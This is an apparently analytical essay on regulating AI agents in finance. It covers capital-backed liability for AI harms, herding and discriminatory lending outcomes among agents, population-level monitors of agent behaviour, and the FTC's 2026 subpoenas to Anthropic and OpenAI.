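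The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) warns that AI lets private firms act too fast for human supervisors to keep up. It wants supervisors to use AI themselves and to link their systems directly to the firms' systems. This would help supervisors handle the volume, but they would also be relying on AI models to report on AI models, possibly from the same supplier. Someone would have to test the supervisors' model for the same faults.

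### Liability backed by capital

Financial firms have to hold money against losses, so customers and depositors can usually collect what they are owed, even after a loss as large as JPMorgan's in the London Whale trades. However, small brokers sometimes close without paying arbitration awards that customers have won. The requirement works as well as it does because most financial losses are sums of money with a knowable upper limit.

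Companies could afford to compensate customers for some of the harms AI agents cause. If an agent buys the wrong shares for 10,000 customers and each loses $200, the losses total $2 million, which either a broker or a large AI developer could pay. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told House Democrats that the law should settle who is liable before such systems become entrenched, and that bank regulators should reverse their decision to leave agents out of SR 26-2.

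Liability is much weaker against a catastrophe. Suppose a developer with $50 billion runs a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage:

expected damage = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

expected cost to the developer = 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million a year

The developer can't lose more than it has, so it bears only 5% of the expected damage, and its shareholders would see a $100 million safety measure that removed the whole risk as a waste of money. Raising the capital requirement increases the developer's share proportionally, so at $200 billion it would bear 20%. These figures are invented, but the developer bears less than the full expected damage whenever the possible damage exceeds its assets.

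American nuclear reactor operators must buy insurance, and if the damage from an accident exceeds their coverage, all the operators contribute to a common pool. A similar pool among AI developers would give each of them a reason to care about the others' safety. But American law also caps the nuclear industry's total liability, so the public still bears the largest losses. Insurers would also need to price the risk of AI, and they lack a measure of safety to base that price on.

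### Harm from many agents acting alike

Supervisors who examine companies one at a time can miss harm that no single company or agent causes. Bennett notes that bank supervisors made this mistake before the 2008 crisis and have since relied more on examining several banks at once and on stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare if others got into trouble.

Three researchers at the Spanish bank Santander give a simple mathematical example with AI agents. In the example that de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, construct, two groups of loan applicants are equally creditworthy. One group has thin credit files, so the agents are less certain about its members. Each agent makes a cautious adjustment:

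score = estimate of creditworthiness − λ × uncertainty

The agent penalises uncertainty with weight λ and approves every applicant whose score reaches a cut-off. The control on each agent checks that two applicants with the same score get the same decision, and every agent always passes.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose estimates in both groups are normally distributed with a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 50, the cut-off is 680 and λ is 1. If the uncertainty is 10 points for applicants with thick files and 40 for those with thin ones, the agents approve about 58% of the first group and 34% of the second. Nobody has broken the rule on equal scores, but the bank could still be breaching fair-lending law, which applies to patterns of results.

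The example proves less about groups of agents than the paper's title suggests. One agent working alone would produce the same gap, and a bank that compared approval rates would find it, so the failure was in the choice of check. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call the result "deliberately modest" and do not claim to estimate the effects at real banks.

The number of agents matters more when they belong to different lenders. If five lenders decided independently, an applicant with a 34% chance at each would get at least one approval about 87% of the time (1 − 0.66⁵). If all five used the same model and data, they would make the same decision, and the chance would stay at 34%. An examiner at any one lender would see the same approval rate in both cases.

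The evidence on herding in markets is mixed. World Commerce Review's *How authorities should tackle AI challenges* argues that firms will act together under stress if they buy AI from the same few suppliers, train it on overlapping data and give it similar goals. It argues that this will make markets quieter on most days but crashes worse. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but there is a precedent involving older software. In August 2007, many quantitative funds lost heavily within a few days. Khandani and Lo's *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* traces the losses to funds with similar portfolios probably selling at the same time.

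Experiments with language models are more reassuring, but only about herding that comes from copying. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with AI agents in place of people. The agents relied more on their own information than people do and followed the crowd less, although telling them to maximise profit could make them herd. Agents built on one model could still all buy the same share without copying each other, because they read the same news in the same way.

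At present the sums are too small to move Apple's share price, but they could move a small company's. If the agents at Robinhood put a tenth of their $250 million into a share that normally trades $2 million a day, their orders would add up to more than twelve days of normal trading, even if each order was within its customer's limit.

Bennett regards risks from interacting agents as speculative and would leave them until the problem is clearer. That seems too relaxed for finance, where customers already use a handful of models to manage real accounts. The Santander researchers propose watching the whole population of agents with a measure such as

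M₂ = 1 − D ÷ ln 2

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far the agents' observed behaviour is from what the firm expected. M₂ is 1 when the two match and 0 when they have nothing in common. In one simulation, which they built for the purpose, this kind of monitor raised the alarm earlier than one that waited for a forbidden outcome. It can only be as good as the expectation, and it would miss a harm that was part of normal behaviour from the start.

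But a firm can watch only its own agents. The regulator-run monitors that Kurshan and colleagues propose would use anonymised data from many institutions, which is closer to what is needed. Bennett mentions that FINRA already collects reports of all transactions in American securities markets and searches them by computer for manipulation. If brokers also recorded which orders came from agents and which model each agent used, FINRA could look for models that trade as a herd.

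### The FTC's demands on Anthropic and OpenAI

An inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for consumer protection and competition, is testing how much a government can learn about AI developers without examining them regularly. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer law, in an inquiry that began that summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it reportedly demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

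The FTC needed no new law to open its inquiry, because its general power over unfair or deceptive practices already covers AI companies. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. An investigation also carries less risk that the regulator will be captured by the company than years of friendly meetings do, and the company can challenge the result in court.

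The inquiry resembles the SEC's cases against robo-advisers and probably has the same bias. If a company promised a safeguard that didn't exist, the FTC can compare the promise with the software, as the SEC did with Wealthfront. An unfairness case is harder to prove, because the agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. That test is hard to apply to a dangerous model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory, because the model has no consumers.

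Penalizing companies for broken promises can also discourage them from making promises. The law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight and enforcement in 2027 and advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). This is sensible legal advice, but if every developer follows it, the public will hear less about safety. Supervisors of the kind Wills describes could ask about a safeguard even if the company had never mentioned it.

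The government has begun to ask for some information in advance. The FTC's chairman and the director of national intelligence lead a White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It has told AI laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). These reports would tell officials about failures that a company has recognised. Bank examiners are employed partly to find failures that banks have missed, and the FTC has nobody doing that job inside an AI company.
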